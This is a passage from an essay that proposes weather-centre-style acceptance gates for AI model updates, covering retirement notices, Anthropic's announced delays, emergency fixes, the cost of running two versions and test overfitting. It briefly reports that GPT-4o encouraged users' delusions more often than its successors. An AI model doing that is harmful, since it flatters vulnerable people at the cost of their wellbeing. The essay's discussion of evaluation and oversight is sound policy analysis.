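| Model | Where | Notice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 15 days | Users have to choose another model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 61 days, to 30 November 2026 | Requests fail |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Google Cloud | Six months, to 23 August 2026 | Google shuts the model down |
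| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's API | Date of announcement not listed | From 1 December 2026, requests go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

The details for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini come from oaoage's Japanese list of retirements, *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, and those for Claude 3 Haiku come from Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

A failed request is disruptive but easy to notice. For example, the automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would return an error after that date. Google's approach keeps the customer's program running, but on a model the customer may never have tested, and at that model's price. An insurer would probably prefer a claims system that stops to one that starts making different decisions without warning, while the owner of a small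 website might prefer to keep the site running. A model provider could let customers choose. It could also switch the old version off for an hour a few weeks before retiring it, so that anyone who missed the notice finds out while the old version is still available.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model lose more when its provider shuts it down. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that the shutdown would include customers' fine-tuned versions. These customers have to fine-tune a newer model and repeat their testing, much as ECMWF had to retrain the AIFS for Cycle 50r1.

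### Would companies accept the delay?

An AI company could follow a process like ECMWF's in much less time. The last phase of ECMWF's process took about 12 months for Cycle 43r1 and 11 for Cycle 43r3, but ECMWF spends much of that time merging changes and waiting for enough forecasts on a busy supercomputer. An AI company can test a candidate on thousands of questions in parallel, and it doesn't have to wait for a particular season to do so.

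Updates can also be frequent when the gate is long, because one candidate can enter while another is still going through. For example, the working group for Cycle 45r1 first met in April 2017, three months before Cycle 43r3 entered service. But a fault found late in one version may already be in the next, as happened with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

Competition is a more serious obstacle. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has therefore dropped its promise to follow its recommendations for the industry regardless of what its competitors do.

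Yet Anthropic has accepted some delays. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described four, which the news headlines partly ran together:

- The company paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, which pushed back some launches, as Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
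- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

The release pause is the best evidence that a company will hold back a product that fails a check. The 14-day wait restricts only Anthropic's researchers, so customers could still get an untested update on the first day. None of the four delays happened because a new version did worse than the old one at ordinary work.

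People disagree about how much these delays matter. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when US competitors are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It also estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both sets of estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so they don't confirm each other. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much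 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes 14 days as hopelessly inadequate for slowing dangerous development.

Gould and Bostock explain that waiting does little harm because researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. The same applies to customers during an acceptance gate. If a candidate is 2% better than the model in service, a seven-week delay means customers go without that 2% improvement for seven weeks. The delay does more harm when the new version can do something the old one can't do at all, or when a competitor already offers it.

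Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. Amodei also told an audience at CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. By waiting, it arguably gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT.

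All of this evidence comes from one company, mostly from its own statements, and concerns risks far more serious than a broken spreadsheet formula. It suggests that a delay of a few weeks is feasible when a company takes the danger seriously. It is much less certain that a company would wait that long over a loss that only some customers notice, and large customers may have to require the delay in their contracts.

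### Repairs that can't wait

Sometimes users are safer with an untested repair than with the model they have. If a model starts giving out instructions for making a weapon, the company shouldn't wait four weeks for customers to finish their tests. Weather centres have a short route for urgent fixes. An AI company that has kept the old version has a better option, because it can go back without needing a new model. If the old version has the same fault, the company needs an emergency path for releasing a repair.

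Such a path could consist of a narrow test of the repair, a few hundred questions from the regression set and approval from someone outside the product team. These checks would miss a lot. Even after testing its 100-word instruction for Claude Code for several weeks, Anthropic had not found the harm it did. An emergency repair should therefore expire after, say, eight weeks unless it has passed the full seven-week gate. The company could also publish how often it uses the path, since product teams in a hurry will be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent.

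### The cost of two versions

A parallel run takes a weather centre a lot of computing. Yang and Manikin list the parallel runs of GFS version 16 as needing 100% more computing, and a year of retrospective runs as needing two petabytes of storage. A global forecast takes the same amount of computing however many people use it, so running a second model roughly doubles the total.

A chatbot's costs depend mainly on how many requests it answers. Copying 1% of requests to a candidate model adds about 1% to the computing while the test runs, so five updates a year with two weeks of shadow running each would add only about 0.2% to the annual total. While the old and new versions are both in service, each user talks to only one of them, so the number of replies stays the same. The extra cost comes from servers kept ready for a model few people use. Keeping 20 spare servers for the old version would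 add 2% to a service with 1,000. Staff also have to maintain the old version and fix its security problems, which may cost more than the servers.

Old versions can also do harm. People who stayed with GPT-4o were using a model that had encouraged delusions more often than its successors did. A company should be able to shorten the overlap between versions when it considers the old one unsafe, as long as it gives the reason.

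### When passing the gate becomes the goal

Developers who know the tests will tune their models to pass them, even if nobody intends to cheat. After a few releases, a candidate may do very well on the five protected behaviours and worse on everything else. ECMWF avoids a single overall score partly for this reason, but a gate with fixed limits can't eliminate the problem.

The best protection is a test the developers can't have seen. A parallel run gives weather centres such a test, and replay can give an AI company one if it includes conversations from after the company froze the candidate. A separate team could hold the regression set's questions and replace a third of them with each release, keeping the rest for comparison with older versions.

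The company also needs to find out whether the gate works. After each release, it can compare what the tests predicted with the faults that users and monitoring found, as OpenAI did with its replays. If a serious fault gets through, the company should add a test for that fault. If a check hasn't stopped a release in a long series of them, the company might replace it, although a check for a rare disaster may still be worth keeping.
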